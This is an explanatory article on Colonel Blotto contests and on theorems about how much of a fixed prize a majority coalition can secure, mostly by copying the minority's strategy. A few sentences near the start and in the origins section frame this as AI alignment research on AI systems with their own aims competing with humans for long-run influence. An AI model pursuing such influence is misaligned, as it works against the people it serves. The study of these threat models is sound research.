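# How much of a contested resource a majority of agents can secure

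## The contest, the majority and what it means to secure a share

Many contests are over something fixed, such as seats in a parliament, customers in a market or deposits of a raw material, so whatever one competitor gains, the others lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a large literature on such contests. One question is how much of the prize a majority can be sure of winning if its members act together, where a majority means more than half of the players or the holders of more than half of the budget. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, took up this question in 2017. They were considering a future in which most powerful AI systems serve human interests and some do not.

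In a small example, two sides, one with 60 units and one with 40, simultaneously divide their units over ten equally valuable battlefields. They place whole units, and whoever has more on a battlefield takes it. The larger side has 60 percent of the units, but no fixed placement guarantees it six battlefields if the smaller side guesses that placement. If the larger side puts 6 units on each battlefield, for instance, the smaller side can put 7 on each of five battlefields and take all five. No other fixed placement does better, because the larger side's five most thinly held battlefields never have more than 30 units in total, so 35 units are always enough to take them.

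The larger side can improve on this by rolling dice. It sorts the battlefields into five pairs and, for each pair, sets aside 12 units and rolls a die. Depending on the roll, one battlefield gets 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 units and the other gets the rest of the 12. If the smaller side has put 4 units on a battlefield, the larger side wins there with four of the six possible amounts. In general, it wins against j units (for any j up to 12) with probability 1 − j/12, counting a tie as half a win. The larger side therefore wins 10 − 40/12, or 6⅔, of the ten battlefields on average, however the smaller side splits its 40 units, provided it puts no more than 12 on any battlefield. Any units beyond 12 are wasted, which raises the larger side's average.

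The construction goes back to the game theorist Sergiu Hart. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, proves that for budgets like these the smaller side has a randomised plan that holds the larger side to exactly this average. His theorem gives the larger side a lead (battlefields won minus battlefields lost, as a fraction of all ten) of 1 − 40/60 = 1/3, or 6⅔ battlefields to 3⅓.

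### The Colonel Blotto game

The contest is an instance of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players simultaneously divide their fixed budgets among several battlefields. Bids cannot be negative or add up to more than the player's budget. The highest bid on a battlefield takes its whole value, however narrow the margin, and unspent units are worth nothing. Battlefields may differ in value, and the budget may consist of whole units or be freely divisible. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives every tie to the same player for simplicity, while *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) splits the battlefield's value evenly, which is the convention used above. Battlefields usually represent other kinds of contest, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues mention voting districts, candidate drugs that competing companies might develop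 first, and local markets that tend to end up with one dominant firm.

Even between equal budgets no fixed allocation is safe. Take two players with 50 freely divisible units each and ten battlefields, and let the first player put 5 units on each. The second player puts nothing on one battlefield and 5 5/9 units on each of the other nine, and wins nine to one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the general argument. Whatever the first player's allocation, the rival gives up some battlefield on which the first player has spent something, spreads the units this frees over all the others, and narrowly outbids the first player on every one of them. The rival's allocation is no safer. Had the first player known it, simply playing the same allocation would have brought in half the total value instead of a tenth. (With whole units the rival has to round, and against an even spread of 50 it wins eight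 battlefields instead of nine. With only two battlefields the trick gains nothing, since the rival gives up one to win one.)

A player whose allocation the opponent can predict is therefore at a disadvantage, which the player can avoid by randomizing with the right probabilities. Game theorists call a plan like the one with the dice a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over actions from which the player draws the actual action. The opponent may know the distribution without knowing the result of the roll.

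### Players, shares and coalitions

The general arguments about majorities need a definition of a game that covers more than Blotto. In a game with n players, player i chooses an *action* aᵢ, which in Blotto is a complete division of the budget, and receives a share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ). The share depends on everyone's actions and possibly also on x, a fact about the world that the players may not know, such as where the richest deposits lie. A game is *unit-sum* if no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1. Blotto is unit-sum if a player's share is the value they win divided by the total value of the battlefields, so that 6⅔ battlefields out of ten is a share of 2/3.

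A *coalition* is a set of players who choose their actions jointly and count their winnings together. Its mixed strategy is a probability distribution over combinations of its members' actions, so the members can all act on the same die roll.

Subtracting 1/n from every player's share turns an n-player unit-sum game into a zero-sum game. This doesn't change anyone's incentives, because it lowers every player's payoff by the same constant. It subtracts m/n in total from a coalition of m players, so the coalition breaks even in the zero-sum game exactly when its original share is proportional to its size. The claim that a majority should at least be able to avoid a loss is therefore stronger than it sounds, because it requires the majority to secure at least its proportional share, and it is false for some games.

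A game is *symmetric* if the payoffs depend on what was played and not on which player played it. In one symmetric unit-sum game, three players each choose red or blue. If all three choose the same colour, each gets 1/3; otherwise the two who agree get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose red and player 3 chooses blue, so that the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If player 1's action is then given to player 2, player 2's to player 3 and player 3's to player 1, the actions become blue, red, red and the shares become 0, 1/2, 1/2. The shares move with the actions, and symmetry requires this for every reshuffling of the actions among the players.

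*Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) explains that Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin misstated the symmetry condition in a well-known 1986 paper. Their formula permutes the players in one direction and the actions in the other. This makes no difference with two players, because a swap is its own reverse. With three or more, the faulty condition is stricter than symmetry, according to *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013). In a unit-sum game, it would require every player to get 1/n whatever anyone did, leaving nothing to compete for. The colour game meets the correct condition but fails the faulty one.

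Symmetry in this sense also excludes some games that look fair, because an action must mean the same thing whoever takes it. In one such game, each player names a partner, and two players earn a reward if they name each other. If players 1 and 2 have named each other and then swap actions, each names themselves and they no longer form a pair.

### Two kinds of majority

The side with 60 units has a majority of the budget but not of the players, since there are only two. The game is also not symmetric, because the larger side can make allocations that the other has too few units to make. Results about majorities of players in symmetric games therefore do not automatically apply.

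A coalition with a majority of both the players and the units can still lose a battlefield to a single opponent who spends less on it. If three of five players with 20 units each form a coalition, they hold 60 of the 100 units. In the multiplayer game that Boix-Adserà and colleagues define, the highest single bid wins a battlefield. If each of the three allies bids 3 units and one opponent bids 4, the opponent wins, although the coalition has spent 9. The contest becomes one of 60 units against 40 only if the players on each side can pool their units into joint bids. A majority of the players can also hold a minority of the units. Three players with 10 units each outnumber two players with 35 each but hold only 30 of the 100 units.

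### Guaranteed, equilibrium and proportional shares

"How much does the majority get?" can mean at least three things, and informal arguments often slide from one to another.

The *guaranteed share* is the expected share a coalition can obtain whatever the others do. In the 60-against-40 contest it is 2/3, and the dice strategy obtains it. Because this is an average, an unlucky roll against certain opposing allocations can still leave the larger side with only three battlefields in a single play. The guaranteed share also depends on what the coalition knows. The dice strategy requires only the size of the opposing budget, but a side that could see its opponent's allocation before placing its own units would be in a much stronger position.

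An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the equilibrium share is what a player gets when everyone plays that way. With two players and a fixed total, the equilibrium share and the guaranteed share are the same number. This is John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Paarporn and Marden state for Blotto:

the highest average a player can ensure by committing to a mixed strategy first = the lowest average to which the opponent can hold that player by committing first.

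A player who learns the opponent's mixed strategy therefore cannot count on getting more, as long as the opponent has chosen it well and the rest of the game is known. Paarporn and Marden, writing for control engineers, compare the equilibrium value to the worst-case bound that an engineer designs a controller to meet.

With three or more players acting separately, the equality can fail. In the colour game, it is an equilibrium for each player to toss their own coin, which gives each 1/3 on average. But no player can guarantee 1/3, because the other two might agree to follow a single coin toss. The remaining player then matches them half the time, getting 1/3 when they match and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/6. The pair averages 5/6. So a player's equilibrium payoff can exceed what that player can secure once others coordinate, and a coalition that coordinates may be able to guarantee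 well over what its members got before.

The *proportional share* is the coalition's fraction of the players or of the budget, which is 2/3 for the pair in the colour game and 0.6 for the side with 60 units. It is only a benchmark, since the rules of neither game award it to the coalition. In both examples the majority can guarantee itself more than its proportional share, but they don't show that a majority always can.

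### Origins

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921, in a paper that, according to Boix-Adserà and colleagues, was also the first to describe pure and mixed strategies. Accounts differ on when he solved the case of equal budgets and three battlefields. Paarporn and Marden credit the 1921 paper, while Dziubiński, like Boix-Adserà and colleagues, credits a 1938 work by Borel and Jean Ville. In 1950 Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner, in a research memorandum for the US Air Force, named the game Colonel Blotto and solved it for unequal budgets on two battlefields. The economist Brian Roberson solved the case of unequal budgets on three or more equal battlefields in 2006, for divisible budgets. The work on coalitions came from AI alignment research. In January 2017 the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved theorems on how much a majority of players can secure in a symmetric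 unit-sum game, one of them by having the majority copy the minority's mixed strategy. (Her written definition of symmetry has the Dasgupta–Maskin slip, but she evidently meant the correct condition, because one of her proofs uses a game that meets only that one.) Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) named the premise that her argument needs when the players are people and AI systems: whatever an AI system with aims of its own could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do about as well.

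## What copying the minority's strategy guarantees

Suppose five of the seven players in a symmetric unit-sum game form a coalition, and the other two also act together. The two have chosen a mixed strategy in which both take action A with probability 0.7, and one takes A and the other takes B with probability 0.3. The five know these probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Taylor proposes that the five copy this strategy. Two of them pair up and make their own draw with the same probabilities, another two do the same with a separate draw, and the fifth takes any action.

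The game now contains three pairs that behave alike, and because the game is symmetric, all three have the same expected share. These shares can't total more than 1, so on average the outsiders get at most 1/3 and the coalition gets at least 2/3. The coalition doesn't need to know what A and B achieve or why the outsiders chose them.

### The proof

The second of Taylor's two theorems gives the general result. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. Then, whatever mixed strategies the other players use, the coalition has a reply that wins it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average. The cases between these fractions are easier to see by counting players. Suppose the majority has M players and there are m outsiders. Let q be the number of complete groups of size m that fit into the majority, and let r be the number of players left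 over, so that M = qm + r.

1. Treat all the outsiders as one group. If they form several coalitions that draw separately, their mixed strategies still combine into a single probability distribution over lists of m actions. Call it π.
2. Divide the majority into q groups of m players and r spare players. Each group draws its m actions from π, independently of every other group. The spare players take some fixed action.
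3. Now imagine that the outsiders trade places with one of the copying groups, member for member. Both groups draw from π and neither draw depends on anyone else's, so every combination of actions is exactly as likely after the trade as before. Since the game is symmetric, the shares move with the actions. The outsiders and the copying group must therefore expect the same total share, e.
4. The same holds for every copying group, so the q + 1 groups together expect (q + 1)e. The spare players expect zero or more, and everything adds up to 1. Hence e is at most 1/(q + 1), and the majority expects at least q/(q + 1).

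The fact x about the world is the same before and after the trade, so the bound holds for every possible x, which is what Taylor wanted. A coalition that copies doesn't need a good guess about x, because if the outsiders' plan suits the world, so do the copies. But it does need to know the outsiders' mixed strategy, which is hard in practice.

### What the proof relies on

The third step requires the allies to make their random choices independently. Suppose three players each choose red or blue, and whoever is alone on a colour takes the prize (if all three choose the same colour, each gets 1/3). The outsider tosses a fair coin. If each ally copies this with a separate coin, every player expects 1/3, so the pair expects 2/3. If the allies share one coin, all three players match half the time and the pair gets 2/3, but the other half of the time the outsider is alone on a colour and takes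 everything. The pair's average drops to 1/3, even though each ally still chooses each colour with probability 1/2.

In the earlier colour game, where the two who agree win, a shared coin had the opposite effect and raised the pair's average to 5/6. So correlation between the copying groups can help or hurt, depending on the rules. Separate draws are safe under any symmetric rules, but they are often not the best reply. In the game where the rarer colour wins, for example, the allies could choose different colours. The outsider then has to match one of them, and the other takes the whole prize.

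The members of a copying group must share a draw because the outsiders share theirs, but the groups share nothing with one another. Taylor considers this an advantage of the plan. A small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a secret shared by the whole majority is implausible. Under the plan, each group of m players only has to keep its own secret, just as the outsiders must keep theirs.

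The fourth step needs the rule that no share is negative. A coalition of three against two has one copying pair and one spare player. If the rules could fine the spare player the whole prize, worth 1, the two pairs would have 2 to divide and would each get 1. The coalition's total would then be zero, because its spare player's loss would cancel its pair's gain. In a unit-sum game, a spare player can't get less than zero. If the majority divides exactly into groups of m, it has no spare players and the proof doesn't need this rule. The step also needs a fixed total, a premise that *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* disputes for technological races.

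Symmetry allows groups to trade places. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, proves that a game is symmetric if swapping any two players' actions also swaps their payoffs and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Two groups can trade places through m such swaps. Each swap is its own reverse, so the slip in Taylor's written definition of symmetry doesn't affect her proof.

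However, even-handed rules are not enough. Suppose seven players sit round a table in seats numbered 1 to 7. The players in seats 1, 2 and 4 form a trio, and shifting all three seats the same number of places round the table gives another trio, such as 2, 3 and 5. Each player belongs to three trios and backs one of them. If all three members of a trio back it, they split the prize. If no trio succeeds, everyone gets 1/7. Two trios can't both succeed, because any two have a member in common. The rules treat every seat the same, yet if the players in seats 1, 2 and 4 back their own trio, they take everything. The other four are a majority, but they cannot prevent this because they contain no complete trio.

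Ham calls a game "fully symmetric" if every rearrangement of the players leaves the rules unchanged. A game is "standard symmetric", as this one is, if for any two players, some rearrangement that leaves the rules unchanged moves the first into the second's position. Taylor's proof needs full symmetry because the four players can't copy an advantage that comes from where the other three sit.

Taylor raises a practical version of this problem. The best way to gain resources usually depends on an agent's location, but the actions in her model have to mean the same thing for everyone. For example, "mine the hill behind our camp" is no use to a group that has camped elsewhere, though "mine the nearest hill" might be. She suggests treating an action as a way of turning an agent's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. She leaves open how to interpret another agent's behaviour as such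 an action so that someone else could copy it.

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a critical essay on the term, points out that the theorem also differs from the argument that gave "strategy-stealing" its name. The original argument concerns games in which two players take turns, both have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. In such a game the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. This argument only rules out the strategy's existence, so nobody has to know the strategy, whereas Taylor's majority has to actually copy the minority's.

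*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* objects that the theorem assumes knowledge of the other players' strategies and a coalition of a certain size. The first objection is serious. The second is weaker, because q is at least 1 for any majority, so the bound is at least one half. The coalition's size still matters, but unevenly.

### How the guarantee rises with the majority

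As a worked example, here is what the bound q/(q + 1) gives for several majorities out of 100 players.

| Majority | Outsiders | Copying groups (q) | Spare players | Share the majority can secure by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 75 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |

A majority of 60 players is guaranteed no more than a majority of 55, because neither has enough players for a second copying group. A second group requires at least twice as many players as there are outsiders. With 66 players against 34, the majority is still guaranteed only 50 percent. With 67 against 33, it has two groups and its guarantee rises to 66⅔ percent. The next increases come at 75 and 80 players.

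The guarantee equals the majority's proportional share when the majority divides exactly into groups of m. Otherwise, the spare players make it lower. In the row with 60 players, the 20 spare players are 20 percent of everyone. In the worst case they get nothing, and their 20 percent is split equally between the two groups of 40. One of those groups is the outsiders, so the majority loses 10 percentage points. In general, the shortfall is the spare players' fraction of all players divided by q + 1.

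The shortfall is largest just below a two-thirds majority, where it approaches one sixth of the prize. Just below three quarters it approaches one twelfth, and from 90 percent upwards it is less than one percentage point. A very large majority can therefore treat the guarantee as proportional to its size. A narrow majority is guaranteed half, and extra members don't increase that share until there are enough of them to make up a second group.

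### A game that holds the majority to the bound

One might hope that a cleverer plan than copying would find some use for the spare players. When Taylor published the theorem, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong at first took it to mean only that a majority can always avoid a loss in a symmetric zero-sum game. Taylor agreed that it promised the majority its proportional share and no more. Both were assuming too much, because for most sizes the majority isn't sure even of that. Armstrong soon found a symmetric game that a majority loses, and a commenter with the username cousin_it then proposed a simpler one, which he adopted. (The commenter's first suggestion was a game about naming partners. Armstrong turned it down because it isn't symmetric.)

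Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone on the more common colour pays 1, and the players on the rarer colour divide the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Two allies choose one colour each, and the other three, who are also allied, can reply in four ways.

| The three choose | Players on red and blue | Gain of the two | Gain of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red | 4 and 1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −3 |
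| 2 red, 1 blue | 3 and 2 | −1 + 1½ = ½ | −2 + 1½ = −½ |
| 1 red, 2 blue | 2 and 3 | −1 + 1½ = ½ | −2 + 1½ = −½ |
| 3 blue | 1 and 4 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −3 |

The three lose at least ½ whatever they do. Randomising can't help, since no average of these results is better than the best of them. Armstrong points out that seeing the other side's choices first doesn't help them either.

Adding 1 to every player's payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game in which the players on the rarer colour split the prize. A player who paid 1 now gets 0. A single winner, who gained 4, gets the whole prize, and two winners, who gained 1½ each, get half of it each. The majority gets nothing if all its members choose the same colour. If they divide two to one, they get half the prize when the two outsiders choose different colours and all of it when the outsiders choose the same one. They can therefore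 secure half without knowing anything about the other side. This means 60 percent of the players can secure exactly 50 percent of the prize.

The proof of the theorem already contains the reason. When both sides play well, there are two pairs, each with one member on red and one on blue, and a fifth player who has to join one of the colours. That colour becomes the more common one, so the fifth player gets nothing and the two pairs share the prize equally. (Whether anyone would stay in a coalition on those terms is a separate question.)

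Armstrong's general version has m outsiders and m colours. The players on the least common colour in use split the prize equally, and if several colours tie, the players on all of them share it. The outsiders take one colour each, so every colour is in use. Suppose t colours are least common, with c players on each. There are ct winners, of whom t are outsiders, so the outsiders get t/(ct) = 1/c of the prize.

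The majority wants c to be as large as possible. But with M + m players and m colours, the least common colour has at most (M + m)/m players, which rounds down to q + 1. The outsiders are therefore sure of at least 1/(q + 1), so the majority can't get more than q/(q + 1). Copying secures this share, so for any M and m, no plan can guarantee more in every symmetric unit-sum game.

Armstrong's own derivation uses the payments. He sorts as many players as possible into complete sets of m different colours, with the outsiders forming one of the sets. Payments within these sets cancel out, so the sets gain only from the r spare players, who lose 1 each. With q + 1 sets, the outsiders win r/(q + 1), which is ½ in the five-player game.

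He also observes that a majority arbitrarily close to two thirds may not be able to get more than half. With 19 players against 10, for instance, the majority is 65.5 percent of the players. The game has ten colours, and 29 players are too few to put three on every colour, so c is at most 2 and the majority gets half.

### Is it being a majority that costs them?

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that the example depended on unusual rules that penalize the larger group of players for its size. The commenter also argued that "majority" was the wrong word for the losing coalition, which loses because it has an odd number of members. With seven players and two colours, a majority of four beats a minority of three. The four put two members on each colour, and the three outsiders can't divide evenly, so the four get at least 2/3 of the prize despite being only 57 percent of the players.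 The commenter added that with m colours, only coalitions whose size is a multiple of m can guarantee a win.

The positive half of this is nearly right. A coalition whose size is a multiple of m can spread its members evenly over the m colours and get at least its proportional share. It gets more than that share unless the total number of players is also a multiple of m. The negative half holds for two colours but fails for three. Suppose four of five players put two members on red, one on green and one on blue. The fifth player can join only one colour, so green or blue still has a single player, who belongs to the four, and the four take everything.

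The commenter is right that majorities aren't inherently at a disadvantage in the colour game. In the original game, with five players and two colours, a majority of four takes the whole prize by putting two members on each colour.

But the bound depends only on the majority's size, so it must hold even if the game is chosen after that size is known. The four who do so well with two colours do badly with three. Their three opponents take one colour each, seven players are too few to put three on every colour, and the four get only half. The same can happen to any majority that isn't an exact multiple of the minority, since some of its members are always surplus in the game with m colours. Majorities of 75 or 90 in 100 have no surplus members and can secure at least their proportional share by copying, in any symmetric unit-sum game.

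It is harder to judge whether rules like these are unusual. Agents often do better by choosing what few others choose. For instance, sellers choosing between markets each earn less in the crowded one. But few real contests will be as extreme as the colour game, and a majority that knows the rules can look for a better reply than copying.

### A game in which any majority takes nearly everything

In some games, by contrast, even a bare majority can get almost the whole prize. Taylor's first theorem is that for any number of players n and any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority can get at least 1 − ε on average.

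The game she uses has k numbered actions, with k large enough that 1/k is no more than ε. The players who took the most common action split the prize equally, and a tie goes to the action with the lower number. The majority picks an action at random, with equal probabilities, and all its members take it. Because they are more than half of the players, theirs is always the most common action. An outsider who doesn't know the draw hits on the same action with probability 1/k, and even then gets less than 2/n of the prize, because more than n/2 players are sharing it. There are fewer than n/2 outsiders, so together they expect less than

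(n/2) × (2/n) × (1/k) = 1/k,

which is at most ε, and the majority gets the rest.

With 100 actions, 51 of 100 players expect more than 99 percent of the prize. The colour game in which the two who agree win is the case with three players and two actions. With ten colours, the pair's average would rise from 5/6 to 29/30.

Here the whole majority has to act on a single secret draw, whereas the copying plan needs no shared secret. If the outsiders learn the draw, they take the same action, everyone gets an equal share, and the 51 players' combined share falls from over 99 percent to 51 percent.

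Armstrong's colour game can produce an even more lopsided result without any secret. With 100 players and 51 colours, any majority can put one member on each colour and any remaining members on the first. No outsider can then be alone on a colour. The outsiders are also too few to join every colour that has only one majority member, so at least one majority member stays alone and the majority takes the entire prize.

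*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* discounts the theorem because it covers only a very specific type of game. That does make the theorem a weak reason to expect majorities to take nearly everything in practice. But Taylor uses it to draw a conclusion about minorities, and a specific game is enough for that. A strategy that secured a minority some fixed fraction of the prize in every symmetric game would have to work in this one too, and here the majority can hold the minority below any given fraction. She therefore looked for general strategies only for majorities. The cutoff is exactly half of the players. If 50 of 100 players know the mixed strategy of the other 50, they can copy it and expect half the prize, while 49 players can't count on any fixed fraction.

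## How much a larger budget wins in a Colonel Blotto contest

The copying bound must hold in every symmetric game, so in many games it is lower than what a majority gets. The exact amount can often be calculated for a particular game. Suppose the members of a majority pool their units and bid jointly in a Colonel Blotto contest, and their opponents do the same. The contest then has two players, and a majority means more than half of the total budget. In this section, units are freely divisible and, unless otherwise stated, battlefields are equally valuable.

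The result depends mainly on the *budget ratio* b, the smaller budget divided by the larger one. If there are enough battlefields, the smaller side gets b/2 of the total value and the larger side gets 1 − b/2. With 60 units against 40, b is 2/3, so the smaller side gets 1/3 and the larger side gets 2/3. The dice strategy produced the same split with whole units.

These are equilibrium shares, and each side can also guarantee its own, whatever the other side does. The usual proofs that equilibrium and guaranteed shares are equal are hard to apply here, because a side's winnings jump when a tie turns into a narrow win. In *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) therefore prove the equality directly for divisible budgets.

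### One battlefield at a time

With ten battlefields, a side could randomise over an enormous number of complete allocations. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, Roberson splits the problem into two steps. He first finds the right distribution of bids for each battlefield separately. He can do this because a side's average winnings depend only on how often it bids each amount on each battlefield, and not on whether a high bid on one battlefield tends to go with a low bid on another. He then finds a way to draw all the bids jointly so that their total never exceeds the budget.

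The first step resembles an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder gets the prize but everyone pays their bid. Unspent units in Blotto are worthless, so a side saves nothing by holding them back, but a unit used on one battlefield is not available for another, and this lost opportunity plays the role of the payment. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) shows that the condition for a best bid on a battlefield is the same as in an all-pay auction without a budget limit. The two sides value the prize differently in that auction, because units are scarcer for the smaller side and it will give up fewer of them for a battlefield. With 60 units against 40 on ten battlefields, a battlefield is worth 12 units to the smaller side and 18 to the larger, according to the formulas in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, a survey by Kovenock and Roberson (2010).

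In the equilibrium of this auction, the larger side bids an amount between 0 and 12 units, with every amount equally likely. The smaller side bids nothing with probability 1/3 and otherwise also bids between 0 and 12 with every amount equally likely. Neither side can improve on this:

- If the smaller side bids y units, it wins with probability y/12. The battlefield is worth 12 units to it, so the bid brings in y units on average, which is what it cost. Every bid up to 12 does equally well.
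- If the larger side bids x units (more than zero), it wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(x/12), or 1/3 + x/18. That is worth 6 + x units to it, so it is 6 units ahead whatever x it chose.

The average bids are 6 and 4, so over ten battlefields the two sides spend 60 and 40 units on average, as they should.

Bichler and Ghosh give a way to check the result without using prices. Against the larger side's bids, each unit the smaller side bids wins at most 1/12 of a battlefield on average, so its 40 units win at most 3⅓ battlefields. Against the smaller side's bids, the larger side can win a third of the ten battlefields by bidding almost nothing, and each unit it bids adds at most 1/18 of a battlefield. Its 60 units win at most 10/3 + 60/18, or 6⅔. The two maxima add up to ten, so each side is already winning as many battlefields as it can. For other budgets, the same calculation gives the smaller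 side a share of b/2 and the larger side 1 − b/2, where b is the smaller budget divided by the larger.

### Spending exactly the budget

If a side drew its ten bids independently from these distributions, the total would equal the budget on average but would often exceed it. Bichler and Ghosh point out that the budget leaves no room for this. A total that averages 60 and never exceeds 60 must be 60 every time. The side must therefore link its bids, so that a high bid on one battlefield forces lower bids elsewhere.

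The larger side can do this with the dice strategy, using a continuous draw instead of a die. It again gives each of the five pairs of battlefields 12 units and splits them at a random point, so every bid has the right distribution and the bids always total 60.

The smaller side's problem is easiest to see if it has 36 units instead of 40. The budget ratio is 0.6, so it should bid on each battlefield with probability 0.6. To do this, it picks six of the ten battlefields at random, groups them into three pairs and splits 12 units within each pair in the same way. It spends 36 units every time and wins three battlefields on average.

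With 40 units, each battlefield should get a bid with probability 2/3, but two thirds of ten is not a whole number. Bichler and Ghosh therefore randomly choose six battlefields that will certainly get a bid, one that will get a bid with probability 2/3, and three that will get nothing. They split the six into two groups of three and give every battlefield in a group the same amount. This leaves three quantities to coordinate: the seventh bid and the two group totals. Each group total should be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 36. Bichler and Ghosh draw the three quantities together from a short list of line segments on which they always add up to 40. Their reduction leaves at most four quantities to coordinate, however many battlefields there are.

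Kovenock and Roberson restate Roberson's 2006 theorem for equal battlefields. When b is more than 2/n, where n is the number of battlefields, the equilibrium distributions on the individual battlefields are unique. There can be many ways to link them across battlefields, and all do equally well.

The 2/n comes from the highest bid. Both sides bid up to 2/n of the larger budget, which is 12 units in the example, and the smaller side can't bid that much unless its whole budget is at least that large. When battlefields differ in value, the highest bid on each one is proportional to its value. Bichler and Ghosh explain that the solution then works exactly when no battlefield is worth more than b/2 of the total value. For 60 units against 40, that limit is a third.

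### Budgets that hold only on average

In a variant called the *General Lotto game*, a side's spending has to stay within its budget on average but may exceed it in any single draw. This removes the second step, because each side can draw its bids separately, and the auction solution is an equilibrium for any budget ratio. Paarporn and Marden give the resulting theorem, in which the smaller side gets b/2 of the total value and the larger side gets 1 − b/2, regardless of the number of battlefields or their individual values.

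*Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) mentions that General Lotto can also be read as a contest over a continuum of identical battlefields, with a limit on the average bid. This explains why the two games agree when there are many battlefields: separate draws average out, so their total hardly varies. The worked example below gives the majority's share in that case. Its last two columns come from the conditions b ≥ 2/n, which makes the share exact, and b ≤ 1/n, which lets the larger side cover every battlefield.

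| Majority's part of the total budget | Budget ratio | Majority's share of the prize | Battlefields needed for this share to be exact | Battlefields on which it wins everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.82 | 59.1% | 3 or more | 1 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 66.7% | 3 or more | 1 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 83.3% | 6 or more | up to 3 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 94.4% | 18 or more | up to 9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.5% | 198 or more | up to 99 |

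In every row the majority gets more than its proportional share, whereas copying guarantees a majority of 60 percent of the players only half of the resource. The share also rises smoothly with the majority's budget. When the budgets are nearly equal, shifting one percent of the total budget to the larger side raises its share by about two percentage points. When the larger side has 90 percent of the total budget, the same shift adds about 0.6 of a point.

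The majority wins at most 8.6 percentage points more than its proportional share, which happens when it has about 71 percent of the budget. Very large majorities gain little because there is little left to take, but the smaller side's loss is large relative to its share. With 1 percent of the budget, it gets about 0.5 percent of the prize, or about half its proportional share.

### Why the smaller side abandons battlefields at random

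Leaving a third of the battlefields empty helps the side with 40 units. Suppose it instead bids on all ten, with every amount between 0 and 8 equally likely. (It can do this by pairing the battlefields and dividing 8 units over each pair.) A bid of 8 then always wins, and each unit the larger side spends wins it 1/8 of a battlefield on average. With 60 units, the larger side wins 7½ battlefields on average, compared with 6⅔ against the equilibrium strategy.

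The smaller side can bid up to 12 on some battlefields if it abandons others. The larger side then wins the abandoned battlefields with tiny bids, but it doesn't know which ones they are, and it needs 12 units instead of 8 to be certain of winning any battlefield. The higher bids it needs hurt the larger side more than the abandoned battlefields help it.

The smaller side needs to choose its battlefields at random. Suppose it has 36 units and bids on six battlefields, and the larger side finds out which six. The larger side can take the other four with negligible bids and use almost all of its 60 units on the six. The budget ratio on those six is still 0.6, so the larger side wins 70 percent of them, or 4.2 battlefields, for a total of 8.2, compared with seven without the information.

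Kovenock and Roberson call the smaller side's plan "guerrilla warfare" and the larger side's plan "stochastic complete coverage". The larger side always puts something on every battlefield, because even a tiny bid wins a battlefield that the smaller side has abandoned.

The weaker the smaller side is, the fewer battlefields it contests. It bids on nb of them on average, which is 6⅔ for 40 units against 60, five for 30 against 60 and two for 12 against 60. Kovenock and Roberson observe that the method reaches its limit at two. A side needs at least two battlefields to divide its budget unpredictably. If it put everything on one, the larger side would know the size of the bid in advance and could match it wherever it had units to spare.

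### When there are few battlefields

The full solution for n equal battlefields, with n at least 3, has four ranges of the ratio between the smaller and larger budgets. When the smaller budget is less than 2/n of the larger, the smaller side does worse than in General Lotto.

| Budget ratio | Smaller side's share |
|---|---|
| b ≥ 2/n | b/2 |
| 1/(n − 1) ≤ b ≤ 2/n | 2/n − 2/(n²b) |
| 1/n < b < 1/(n − 1) | rises in steps from 1/n² towards 2/n² |
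| b ≤ 1/n | 0 |

Roberson's *Errata* (2010), a short correction to his 2006 paper, gives the second formula and settles which formula applies in each range. In the second formula's range, the smaller side always splits its whole budget between two battlefields chosen at random. In the last two ranges, the exact figures depend on who wins a battlefield when both sides put an amount equal to the smaller side's entire budget on it. By the usual convention, the larger side wins that tie.

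Suppose the larger side has 90 units, the smaller side has 10, and there are ten battlefields. The smaller side picks two battlefields at random and divides its 10 units between them at a random point. The larger side also picks two at random and divides 10 units between them in the same way, then puts 10 units on each of the other eight. The smaller side can win a battlefield only if both sides picked it. For any given battlefield this happens with probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, and the smaller side then has more units there half the time. It therefore wins 10 × 1/25 × 1/2 = 0.2 battlefields on average.

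The majority therefore gets 98 percent of the prize, compared with 94.4 percent when there are many battlefields. With nine battlefields instead of ten, it can put 10 units on each and win everything.

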